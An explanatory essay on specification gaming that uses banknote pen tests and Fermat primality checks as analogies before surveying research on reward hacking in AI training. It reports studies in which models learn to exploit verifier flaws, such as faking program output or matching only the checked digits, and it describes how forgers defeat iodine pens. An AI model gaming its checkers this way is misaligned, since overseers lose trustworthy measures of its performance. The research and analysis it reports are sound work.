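# Why checkers that verify surface features invite specification gaming

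## Checkers, surface features and the property that matters

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on a stated objective without achieving what the people who set the objective wanted. The term comes from artificial intelligence (AI), where the problem can arise when developers train a system by scoring its outputs, but the problem itself is much older. People often need to know something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a banknote is real or a piece of work is sound, so they check something easier to see. A *checker* (or *verifier*) is any person, machine, program or model that accepts, rejects or scores an item on that basis. Such a checker can work well for years, then fail once a person or process starts searching for items that pass.

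### The iodine pen

Many US shops test banknotes with a pen filled with iodine solution. The cashier draws a short line on the note, accepts the note if the line stays pale yellow, and refuses it if the line turns blue-black. Carmeli (1991) patented a test of this sort in *Method of detecting counterfeit paper currency*, using a golden-brown liquid of about 0.5 to 2 percent iodine in roughly equal parts of water and alcohol. The patent's title refers to counterfeits, but its first claim is narrower and covers "detecting the starch content therein in excess of the genuine currency".

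Iodine turns dark on ordinary paper because it contains starch, which paper makers add to fill the gaps between wood fibers, stiffen the sheet and stop ink from spreading. Iodine stays pale on currency paper, which is made without starch because it has to soak up ink and hold it, as the Chicago ACS, a local section of the American Chemical Society, explains. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) describes US currency paper as cotton and linen, with no wood fibers and no starch.

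The cashier wants to know whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued this note at the value printed on it. That is the *target property*, the thing a checker is meant to establish. The absence of starch is a *surface feature*, something observable that usually accompanies the target property but can be present without it. The two go together only because of how people happen to make and buy paper. Counterfeiters who use an office printer will probably use office paper, and as long as they do, a test for starch is a decent test for fakes.

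A checker that relies on a surface feature can make two kinds of error. A *false rejection* occurs when it rejects an item that has the target property, and a *false acceptance* occurs when it accepts an item that lacks it. The wrongly accepted item is an *accepted error*. This report avoids "false positive" and "false negative" because "false positive" is used for both kinds of error. In writing about the counterfeit-detection pen, it usually means a good note that turns the ink dark, because the test came out positive for starch. In writing about AI verifiers, it means a bad answer that the verifier accepts.

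The pen makes both mistakes. Clay, in *Limitations of the Counterfeit Detection Pen On United States Currency*, a forensic science project at George Mason University, found that laundry starch or French fry grease alone could make a genuine note fail. Age can have the same effect. ABC13's *Lunchroom Lunacy* (2016) reports that a 13-year-old near Houston tried to buy school lunch with a $2 note from her grandmother. The school's pen did not work on the note, which dated from 1953, and she went without lunch. A campus police officer traced the note to the shop that had handed it out, then took it to a bank, which found that it was real.

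### Coated paper and bleached notes

A forger can get fakes accepted by printing them on paper without starch. Résumé paper often has none, and Corbin, a counterfeit specialist, says in his column *Counterfeit Corner* that many counterfeiters pay extra for such paper because of the pen. A cheaper method is to coat ordinary office paper so that the iodine never reaches the starch. Corbin lists deodorant, hairspray and varnish as coatings, and mentions that an evidence bag of fakes may smell of perfume. Clay got the same effect with nail polish, deodorant and laundry stain remover. She also tried two kinds of hairspray but doesn't report them among her successes, so whether hairspray works may depend on the brand or the amount used.

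The other method is to use real currency paper. The forger washes the ink off a genuine low-value note, often a $5, and prints a $100 on the blank. The pen still leaves a pale yellow line, which correctly indicates that the paper is real. Commenting on one such case in *Foiling Counterfeiting Countermeasures*, the security writer Schneier (2006) points out that merchants thought the pen detected counterfeits, but it verified only the paper.

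The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *The U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve And U.S. Secret Service Announce the Redesign* (2006) noted that the $5 and the $100 had security features in similar places, which also helped fake $100s printed on bleached $5 notes deceive people. A cashier who held one up to the light would see the expected embedded thread and watermark portrait. Only a closer look would show that the watermark was Abraham Lincoln and the printed face Benjamin Franklin. The government said then that these fakes posed no significant economic problem, but it redesigned the $5 anyway. The Federal Reserve's *New $5 Bill Debuts During “Wi-5” Event* (2007) says the thread moved to the other side of the portrait and a large numeral 5 replaced Lincoln in the watermark. Older $5 notes stayed legal tender, so counterfeiters could still get them to bleach.

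Counterfeit-detection pens have also passed fake bills. *Counterfeit bill makers find way to avoid detection* (6abc Philadelphia, 2017) reported that two businesses on one street had accepted fake $100 bills that passed the pen test. A Secret Service agent said in the report that the agency does not recommend the pens. *Multiple Clallam County businesses impacted by realistic-looking counterfeit $100 bills* (KIRO 7, 2026) reported that fakes had passed pen tests in Washington State in November 2026. The sheriff's office told businesses not to rely solely on pens, but did not explain how the notes had passed.

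The pen only partly explains why forgers bleach real notes. Raising the value of a real note is an old trick, and according to the National Research Council's 1993 history, the 1929 redesign gave each denomination its own standard portrait partly to stop it. Real paper also feels right in the hand, which would help forgers even if nobody used the pen. Coatings such as deodorant are better evidence that forgers respond to the checker, since it is hard to think of another reason to put them on a banknote. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) describes small-time criminals developing tricks to defeat the iodine pen and sharing them over the internet.

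### Accurate against whom?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer tests its pen on 1,000 counterfeit notes so it can advertise the result. All the notes are on copier paper. The pen catches 980 and misses 20 that have too little starch to react. The manufacturer prints "Catches 98 percent of counterfeits" on the packet, which is an honest summary of the test.

Then the forgers in one city switch to bleached notes. Of 1,000 of these, the pen catches 4, which happened to have picked up some starch along the way. The iodine is the same and so is the cashier. If a fraction *b* of the fakes are bleached and the rest are on copier paper, the share of fakes that the pen catches is

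(1 − *b*) × 0.98 + *b* × 0.004

The two rates, 0.98 and 0.004, stay fixed throughout. Only *b* moves, and the forgers set *b*.

In the table, 1,000 fakes are mixed with 99,000 genuine notes, and for simplicity the pen never rejects a genuine one. The last column gives the *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted items that are errors.

| Fakes in circulation (invented) | Caught | Accepted errors | Correct verdicts on all 100,000 notes | Hacked share |
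|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on copier paper | 980 | 20 | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| 500 copier paper, 500 bleached | 492 | 508 | 99.49% | 0.51% |
| 1,000 bleached | 4 | 996 | 99.00% | 1.00% |

Overall accuracy barely measures whether a checker stops fakes. In the bottom row, the pen is close to useless, yet it is right 99 percent of the time because nearly every note it tests is genuine. Counterfeits are even rarer in real currency. The Federal Reserve paper *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) puts the likely rate in the United States at about 1 for every 80,000 genuine notes, and at most about 1 in 40,000. At the likely rate, a cashier who accepted every note without looking would be wrong about once in 80,000 notes.

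A checker's accuracy therefore depends on the population of items it checks. The claim that a pen is 98 percent accurate is incomplete unless it specifies the mix of bills, which can differ from one till to the next. Judson finds that nearly 90 percent of fakes of $20 and below are low-quality, typically made with inkjet printers or copiers, so a café that mostly takes $20s is probably closer to the top row of the table than a shop where strangers offer $100s.

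The population can also change quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Counterfeiters turn $5 bills into $100s* (May 2008) reported that bleached notes had been around the capital for about 18 months and already made up about half of the local Secret Service office's counterfeiting cases. That share doesn't measure *b*, because the office was counting cases rather than notes and could count only what reached it, but it does show how far the mix can change in a year and a half. The office thought the scheme was the work of many people acting separately.

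### Checkers in AI training

AI developers need checkers because *reinforcement learning* depends on scores. A model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Then the cycle repeats. This procedure is an *optimizer*, which is any process that produces items and keeps or strengthens those the checker scores highly. A forger who tries hairspray, then nail polish, and keeps using whatever gets past the pen is also an optimizer.

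The comparison with a forger is limited because a forger intends to deceive, while a training procedure needs no intention. Say a model writes eight answers to a question, and two sound more confident than the rest without being any more correct. If the checker scores confidence highly, the next adjustment makes confident answers more likely, even if nothing in the process represents the idea of fooling anyone. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that probability shifts toward features that the evaluator rewards because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. The survey adds that capable models can reason about how they are evaluated, so something closer to intent may develop later.

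This difference matters for defense. The National Research Council's 2007 report suggested publicizing the Secret Service's conviction rate of over 90 percent to deter young opportunists from forging money. An optimizer with no intentions cannot be deterred, so defending against it depends more on the quality of the checker.

The checkers that supply these scores come in several forms. A *reward model* is a model trained on human or AI judgments to give scores that another model is then trained to raise. In the usual recipe, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a single number, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the numbers into a prediction. If answers A and B score *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

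1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. Then they freeze it and train the main model to maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure of how much the model's outputs have changed, and β sets how heavily that change counts against it. The target property here is something like "this is a good answer". The reward model has only the text, and anything in the text that tended to go along with people's choices can raise the score. Wang and colleagues give an authoritative tone and neat formatting as examples.

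An *AI judge* is a language model that developers prompt to grade an answer, often against a written list of criteria called a *rubric*. A rubric for medical advice might include whether the answer mentions side effects and tells the patient when to see a doctor. Judges cost far less than people and don't get tired. But the training target becomes one model's approximation of what people value, and as Wang and colleagues point out, the system being trained inherits that model's blind spots. A rubric narrows what the judge checks, but an answer can meet the criterion of mentioning side effects and still get them wrong.

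In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an automated check supplies the reward. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on test inputs and checks the output. This removes most of the subjectivity from scoring and gets much closer to the target property. A match with the stored answer is nearly the target property itself if the developers want only the right number, but it is again a surface feature if they want sound reasoning, because a lucky guess followed by an invented derivation earns the same reward as a proof.

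Some RLVR verifiers are themselves language models, because a fixed rule can treat two equal answers as different when they are written differently. These verifiers' rates of false acceptance and false rejection vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which collects published measurements, cites one with 33.6 percent false acceptances and 16.2 percent false rejections on a set of mathematics problems. It also cites a specialized reward model that had only 2.0 percent false acceptances but rejected 39.2 percent of correct responses. The researchers made the wrong answers for that second test by corrupting text artificially, and other wrong answers might be accepted more often. On answers chosen to cause trouble, each just a single symbol or a stock phrase for opening a piece of reasoning, the widely used open model Llama-3-70B had an average false acceptance rate of 80.6 percent.

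*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based and model-based verifiers on mathematics, both on a fixed test and in training. The rule-based verifiers often rejected correct answers, and did so more as the models under training grew stronger, so their accuracy fell even when answers changed for reasons other than gaming. The model-based verifiers did better on the fixed test but were more vulnerable to reward hacking in training, where rewards rose without a matching gain in real performance.

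## Why optimizing against a checker finds its mistakes

A verifier can do well on a fixed test and still fail in training, because training keeps producing more of whatever the verifier accepts. The argument that this leads to specification gaming has four premises:

1. The checker accepts some items that lack the target property.
2. The optimizer can reach some of those items, meaning that it will sooner or later produce them.
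3. The checker gives them the same reward as real successes.
4. They are at least as easy to produce as real successes.

If all four hold, the optimizer will raise its score at least partly by producing accepted errors, and nothing in the reward will push it back toward real successes. The share of errors depends on how much easier they are to produce than real successes. The optimizer may keep producing both in roughly the original proportions if they are equally easy, but errors can become most of its accepted outputs if they are much easier.

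Only the Federal Reserve can issue a real note, so every note a counterfeiter gets past a detector pen is an accepted error, however good the paper is. A model in training can raise its score either by getting more errors accepted or by getting better at the task, so its accepted errors may grow faster or slower than its correct answers.

### A test for prime numbers

The Fermat test, which checks whether a whole number *n* is prime, is a good example. It appears in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The test raises a random smaller number *a*, called the base, to the power *n* and divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes.

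Every prime passes for every base, and most composite numbers fail quickly. For *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, the power is 32,768 and the remainder is 8, so 15 fails. A few composites pass with one base and fail with another. For example, 341 (11 × 31) passes with base 2 and fails with base 3. Repeating the test with new bases removes nearly all the mistakes.

It doesn't remove 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Fermat's little theorem states that if *p* is prime and *a* is not a multiple of *p*, then *a*^(*p*−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*. So *a*² leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, *a*¹⁰ does on division by 11, and *a*¹⁶ does on division by 17. Now 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16. It follows that *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by all three primes, and therefore by 561. Multiply by *a* once more and the number passes, for every base that shares no factor with 561. (In this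 version of the test, it passes for the other bases too.)

Composites that pass the test for every base are called *Carmichael numbers*. They have no repeated prime factor, and for each prime factor *p*, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1. Primes satisfy the same condition trivially, because a prime's only prime factor is itself. ARC describes these as two quite different mechanisms for passing the test.

Carmichael numbers are rare. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes, 8,769 composites and only 7 Carmichael numbers, so 99.4 percent of the numbers in that range that pass for every base are prime, which most people would find accurate enough for a checker.

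Suppose, though, that somebody wants a prime with some extra trait and uses the Fermat test to decide what counts as prime. ARC points out that the search may return a Carmichael number if the trait is rare among primes and common among composites. For example, the only prime that is a sum of two positive cubes is 2, which is 1³ + 1³, because *x*³ + *y*³ factors as (*x* + *y*)(*x*² − *xy* + *y*²). Among the numbers from 3 to 10,000, only 1,729 is a sum of two positive cubes and passes the Fermat test for every base. It equals 1³ + 12³, but it is also 7 × 13 × 19. No prime in that range has the trait, so anything the search returns must be one of the test's few mistakes, even though the test is unchanged and nobody set out to fool it.

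The Rabin–Miller test is better than the Fermat test because it also checks the steps on the way to the final power. With base 2, 2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. So 67 squared leaves remainder 1 although 67 is neither 1 nor 560, which cannot happen when the divisor is prime. ARC notes that mathematicians found tests of this strength only in the 1970s and that there is no obvious automatic way to get from the Fermat test to one of them. People can therefore rely on a flawed checker for a long time without having a better one. ARC worries about AI systems that choose actions by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show, because a search for good-looking readings might return a plan to tamper with the sensors.

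### Hackable proxies

Mistakes of this kind are hard to rule out in general. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), give a definition that makes this precise. A *policy* is a rule for acting, such as a language model's way of turning prompts into answers. Write *J*true(π) for the average true reward that a policy π earns, and *J*proxy(π) for the average reward it earns on the stand-in that developers actually use. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

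*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′)

In words, moving from one policy to the other looks like an improvement and makes things worse.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

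That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. For example, suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on 60 percent of days, while another cleans the attic on half of all days and the kitchen every day. The first policy has the higher proxy score, 0.6 to 0.5, but the lower true value, 0.6 to 1.5. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Over a finite list of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist.

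The theorem is strong, but it relies on a strict definition that counts a proxy as hackable if any bad pair of policies exists, even one that no training run would encounter. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The theorem supports the premise that the checker makes mistakes, but leaves open whether an optimizer will find them and benefit from exploiting them.

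### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

A checker can be wrong very often and still train a model well, provided its mistakes are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied verifiers that accept a fraction TPR of correct answers and a fraction FPR of incorrect ones, with luck deciding which. If *p* is the chance that the model gives an incorrect answer, their equation for how training changes it is

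d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)², where *J* = TPR − FPR

Here η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards, both positive, so only *J* determines whether the model improves or gets worse. A verifier that accepts 70 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of incorrect ones makes many mistakes, but its *J* is 0.3, so the model still improves, only more slowly. At *J* = 0 the model learns nothing, and below 0 it gets worse. In their experiments, which trained a model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, the switch between improving and getting worse came at about *J* = 0, as predicted.

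A wrong answer that passes by luck will probably fail next time, so correct answers earn more reward over many attempts. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85 percent with clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent reversed, even though *J* is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only a delay.

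A checker's mistakes are much more dangerous when a model can trigger them reliably. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact checker and added one kind of mistake at a time. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. A rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

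When the checker wrongly accepted answers that were merely close, performance rose and then stopped improving. The usual training method compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same question. By about step 50, nearly every answer passed, so the rewards barely differed.

Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6 percent when it was "python", compared with 85.6 percent for the exact checker. "Python" lowered accuracy more because the models used the word by writing something that looked like a program and then making up its output, whereas a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one of the "python" responses gave −33.054.

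The damage tracked the product of two quantities: how often the trigger appeared before training, and how much more reward responses earned when they contained it. The models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage it gave was too small. The checker's overall error rate predicted the damage poorly. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while a checker that accepted them on both sides, and so made strictly more mistakes, caused only a plateau.

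### When accepted errors outgrow correct answers

When correct answers and accepted errors earn the same reward, the important change is in their proportions. Here is an invented example of a model before and after training.

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20% | 15% |
| Accepted errors | 1% | 80% |
| Rejected answers | 79% | 5% |
| Acceptance, which is the average reward | 21% | 95% |
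| Hacked share | about 5% | about 84% |

Someone who watched only the reward would see a great success. Yet the model gives fewer correct answers than it did at the start.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and idealized training that moves smoothly in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Let *p* be the acceptance rate and *q* the hacked share, so that correctness is *p*(1 − *q*). Its rate of change is

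(1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *p*) − *p* × (rate of change of *q*)

The left-hand term is the model's gain from having more of its answers pass. The right-hand term is its loss from a larger share of those passes being errors. The paper's Proposition 3.1 states that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training exactly when the loss exceeds the gain at some moment. In the example, if the hacked share had stayed where it began, 95 percent acceptance would have meant about 90 percent correctness. The increase in that share lowered correctness by about 75 points.

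Proposition 3.2 covers the hacked share itself. Divide the model's possible answers into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. For each group there is a direction in which to adjust the model's internal numbers so that the group's probability rises fastest relative to its current size. Write these directions as the vectors *g* for correct answers, *h* for accepted errors and *n* for rejected ones. The hacked share grows if and only if

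(*h* − *g*) · (*g* − *n*) + *q* × |*h* − *g*|² > 0

The term containing *q* is the *hack bias*. The reward also strengthens accepted errors, and the larger their share of the accepted answers, the more of the reward's effect goes to them. The hack bias is never negative, and it tends to reinforce itself, because a growing hacked share increases it if the directions stay the same.

The other term, the *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when the adjustments that favor correct answers over rejected ones favor accepted errors even more. Say a model loses many points because it trails off without answering. Training it to finish with a definite answer in the requested format makes correct answers more likely, but may increase confident guesses even more. If the model instead mainly needs to learn to carry digits properly, the term is probably negative, because better arithmetic doesn't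 make guesses more likely.

In the invented example, errors can grow from 1 percent to 80 only if leakage is positive or at least close to it. In the simplest model that Moya and colleagues consider, there is one prompt with one possible answer of each kind, and the condition reduces to *q* > 1/2, which means that errors gain on correct answers only if they already outnumber them. With a hacked share of 5 percent, the correct answers would pull further ahead. Positive leakage is possible in a language model, though not inevitable, because the model uses the same internal numbers for every prompt, so a shortcut that it learns on one question can carry over to others.

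In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, the verifier made the same mistakes in every run, but whether correctness rose or fell depended on the initial hacked share and the features of the rejected answers. They first set the leakage at −1 and the starting hack bias at four times the hacked share. With an initial hacked share of 10 percent, the sum of the two is negative, and reward and correctness rose together. At 30 percent the sum is slightly positive, and correctness rose for a while before it fell. At 50 percent correctness fell throughout. They then kept the initial share at 30 percent and changed only the features of the rejected answers. With leakage at −3 correctness kept rising, and with leakage at +1 it began to fall almost at once.

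They also trained a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples that were 30 percent correct, 30 percent wrong but accepted by the verifier, and 40 percent rejected. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning against the verifier, 99.4 percent of the model's answers on new prompts passed, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The experiment was designed to elicit this failure, with the shortcut in every prompt, so it confirms that the mechanism works in a language model but doesn't indicate how common it is.

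### Why many proxies survive

One objection is that if every checker has mistakes and optimization finds them, there should be far more failures. People constantly optimize against imperfect checkers and often get what they wanted. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

The best evidence for this objection is Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 Python exercises twice, once with rewards from the exercises' original tests, about three each, and once with rewards from a separate set of about 105 tests each. Zhang registered the main predictions in advance. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set, about 48 percent contained real bugs. But on exercises outside the training set,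 the model trained on the weak tests finished only 0.20 points behind the other, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. The proportion of accepted errors stayed close to its level in the first few steps. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

A likely reason is that the bugs had little in common. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the models had produced the same wrong outputs before any training. They read like honest attempts that happened to pass an incomplete set of tests. A bug that passes the tests on one exercise doesn't help on the next, so training had no general trick to strengthen. Zhang limits the finding to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and to short training runs.

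Optimizing against a proxy also does little harm when the optimizer cannot reach the proxy's mistakes. In the model of Rad and colleagues, training can only strengthen answers that already have some chance of appearing, so a wrongly rewarded answer with zero probability stays at zero. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for errors that are merely unlikely. If the proxy and the true reward differ only on answers that the model rarely gives, training on either one leads to nearly the same model.

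Their guarantee weakens quickly as training continues, though. It requires the initial probability of the wrongly rewarded answers to be below a limit proportional to e^(−10*B*²*T*), where *T* is the length of training and *B* is a constant that depends on how the model represents its answers. If *B* is 1, each extra unit of training time makes the limit about 22,000 times stricter. This is a worst-case bound, and a real run may stay safe for much longer. Still, training may reach an error that is rare at the start. Egashira and colleagues saw total collapse from a checker whose initial rate of false acceptances was very low.

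Shang and colleagues add that some of a checker's errors do no harm, even when the model often produces the answers that trigger them. A bad answer that earns too much reward, but still less than the model's current average, generally won't become more common. Other errors even help. If a model is far more likely to produce half-right answers than fully right ones, rewarding the half-right ones can keep it producing them for a long time. A checker that wrongly gives them no credit may get the model to fully right answers sooner.

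Limiting optimization also protects against a verifier's mistakes. In the simulation that began with a 30 percent hacked share, correctness improved before it declined, and anyone who had stopped at the peak would have thought the verifier was good. Researchers have measured the same rise and fall with reward models. It is hard to know when to stop, because the reward keeps rising after correctness peaks, and Moya and colleagues prove that one cannot in general identify the accepted errors from the training record alone.

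### Thin and heavy tails

When a checker gives scores instead of a simple pass, it also matters how large its mistakes can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is an item's true value and *X* is the checker's error. Errors have a *heavy tail* if the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Otherwise the tail is thin. Human height has a thin tail (nobody is ten times taller than average), while wealth has a heavy tail.

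Suppose someone keeps only the items with very high scores. If the errors have a sufficiently thin tail and are independent of true value, a very high score usually reflects both high true value and a large error, so raising the bar selects better items. When true value and error follow the same normal distribution, for example, true value accounts for half of any score on average. If the errors have a heavy tail and the true values don't, a very high score almost always comes from an enormous error. As the bar rises, the average true value of the selected items falls back toward what it would be with no selection. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

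Developers often try to prevent this with the penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the scores have a heavy tail, a model's average score can be as high as you like while its KL divergence is as close to zero as you like. The model can achieve this by very occasionally giving an extremely high-scoring answer. If a model raises the share of its answers that score above *t* to 10/*t*, its average score rises by at least about 10. The table gives the resulting KL divergence for two example distributions.

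| Threshold *t* | Share of answers above it | KL cost if the original share was 1/*t*³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it was e^(−*t*) (thin tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty for the same gain becomes very small as the answers get more extreme, whereas with the thin tail it stays at about 10. In the heavy-tailed case, a model could behave exactly as before 9,999 times out of 10,000 and still have a very high average score.

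Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy-tailed scores. They sampled tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked mostly thin-tailed, although one plot was ambiguous. They also searched directly for texts with extreme scores. Giving the highest-scoring text they found as 1 percent of answers would have increased KL divergence by about 13 units and the average score by about 0.02. This result is reassuring about those two models under that search.

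Thin tails alone are not enough, because the good result also assumes that errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds in practice, and they suggest that its failure explains why other researchers have seen true quality fall under optimization even though reward models look thin-tailed. For example, a checker can judge excellent and terrible items perfectly but make large errors on middling ones. Almost all the highest-scoring items are then middling, however high the cutoff.

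Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. When true value and error are both normally distributed, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the average true value of items that score above a high bar *m* is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and no covariance, true value rises by 0.8 for every point added to the bar. With a covariance of 1, it rises by about 0.71. They show that true value always rises if it varies more than error does, and they call this case benign. But if the variances are swapped, so that *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, and the covariance is −1.5, true value falls by 0.25 for every point added to the bar, even without a heavy tail.

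They also construct a case in which errors have a heavy tail and tend to be largest where true value is lowest. Selecting for higher scores then drives true value to its minimum. Oddly, true value reaches that minimum faster when the tail is somewhat thinner, so the size of the errors matters less in this case than where they occur.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. A pass/fail checker's reward is bounded because no answer can earn more than 1. This rules out enormous scores, but a wrong answer that the checker accepts still earns the same 1 as a correct answer.

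## Features that cost more to fake than to make

Rewarding the wrong answers a checker accepts as much as correct ones does less harm when correct answers are easier to produce. Designers can try to arrange this by checking a feature that costs more to produce for someone who lacks the target property than for someone who has it. This difference is the *cost gap*, where cost includes time, effort and the risk of punishment as well as money.

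Say the feature costs *c*real for someone who has the target property and *c*fake for someone who lacks it, and passing the check is worth *G* to either of them. The feature separates real from fake if

*c*real < *G* < *c*fake

A feature distinguishes honest work from faked work only when the reward justifies the effort of producing the feature honestly but not the greater effort of faking it. If the reward justifies both, everyone produces the feature and the check is useless. If it justifies neither, even honest producers don't bother. A larger difference in effort means that the feature works for a wider range of rewards.

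### Spence's job market

The condition comes from an economics paper, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Half of the applicants, say, are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, because they find studying easier. In this example, education doesn't make anyone better at the job.

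The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some level *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by studying past *y*\*, or by stopping partway, so each applicant picks either zero or *y*\*. The less productive applicants stay at zero if

2 − *y*\* < 1, which means *y*\* > 1

and the more productive ones study if

2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means *y*\* < 2

Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. At 1.5, for example, the education costs one group 1.5 and the other 0.75, so only the second group studies for a gain of 1. If the bar is 2.5, nobody studies, and if it is 0.8, everyone does, and the employer soon discovers that educated workers are worth less than 2 on average.

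How high the bar must be depends on the gain from passing. If the better workers were worth 4 instead of 2, the gain would be 3, and the bar would have to lie between 3 and 6. Everyone would then find it worthwhile to earn a diploma that had sorted applicants well for modest jobs. If education cost both groups the same, no bar would separate them at any wage, which is why Spence calls the difference in costs a critical assumption.

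A check can also separate people perfectly and leave all of them worse off. Without a signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. If the higher wage requires an education level of 1.5, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones get 2 but spend 0.75 on education, leaving them with 1.25.

### Expensive signals and signals that cannot be faked

Biologists have argued for decades about whether a signal must burden its sender to be reliable. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments such as the peacock's plumage are reliable signs of a male's quality because they are a burden to him. This *handicap principle* became the leading explanation of reliable signals in animals after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that he said vindicated it.

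Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model supports a different idea from the one in their title. In the model, the same display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one, which is nearly the same as Spence's assumption. That difference keeps the signal honest, and the harm alone would not. The disagreement is partly about what "handicap" means, since Grafen also wrote that the signal would fail if it harmed good and bad males equally.

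A checker that verifies an expensive feature can still be worth fooling if the feature costs no more to fake than to make. If a government printed every $100 note on $60 worth of gold foil, a forger could buy the same foil for $60 and make $40 on each fake.

A signal can also place no burden on honest producers. Penn and Számadó describe a model by Enquist in which two animals signal before they compete for a resource. Strong and weak animals can each give either of two signals, and neither signal is a burden to produce. A weak animal that gives the signal for "strong" scares off other weak ones, but risks a fight with a strong rival. If it would lose more in those fights than it would gain by bluffing, it does better to signal honestly.

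Laws against forgery work in a similar way, because the threat of prison burdens forgers but not the central bank. But that burden is proportional to the forger's chance of getting caught. According to the National Research Council's 1993 history, forgery was punishable by hanging in England from 1697 to 1832. Courts condemned about 600 counterfeiters to death in that time, but counterfeiting continued.

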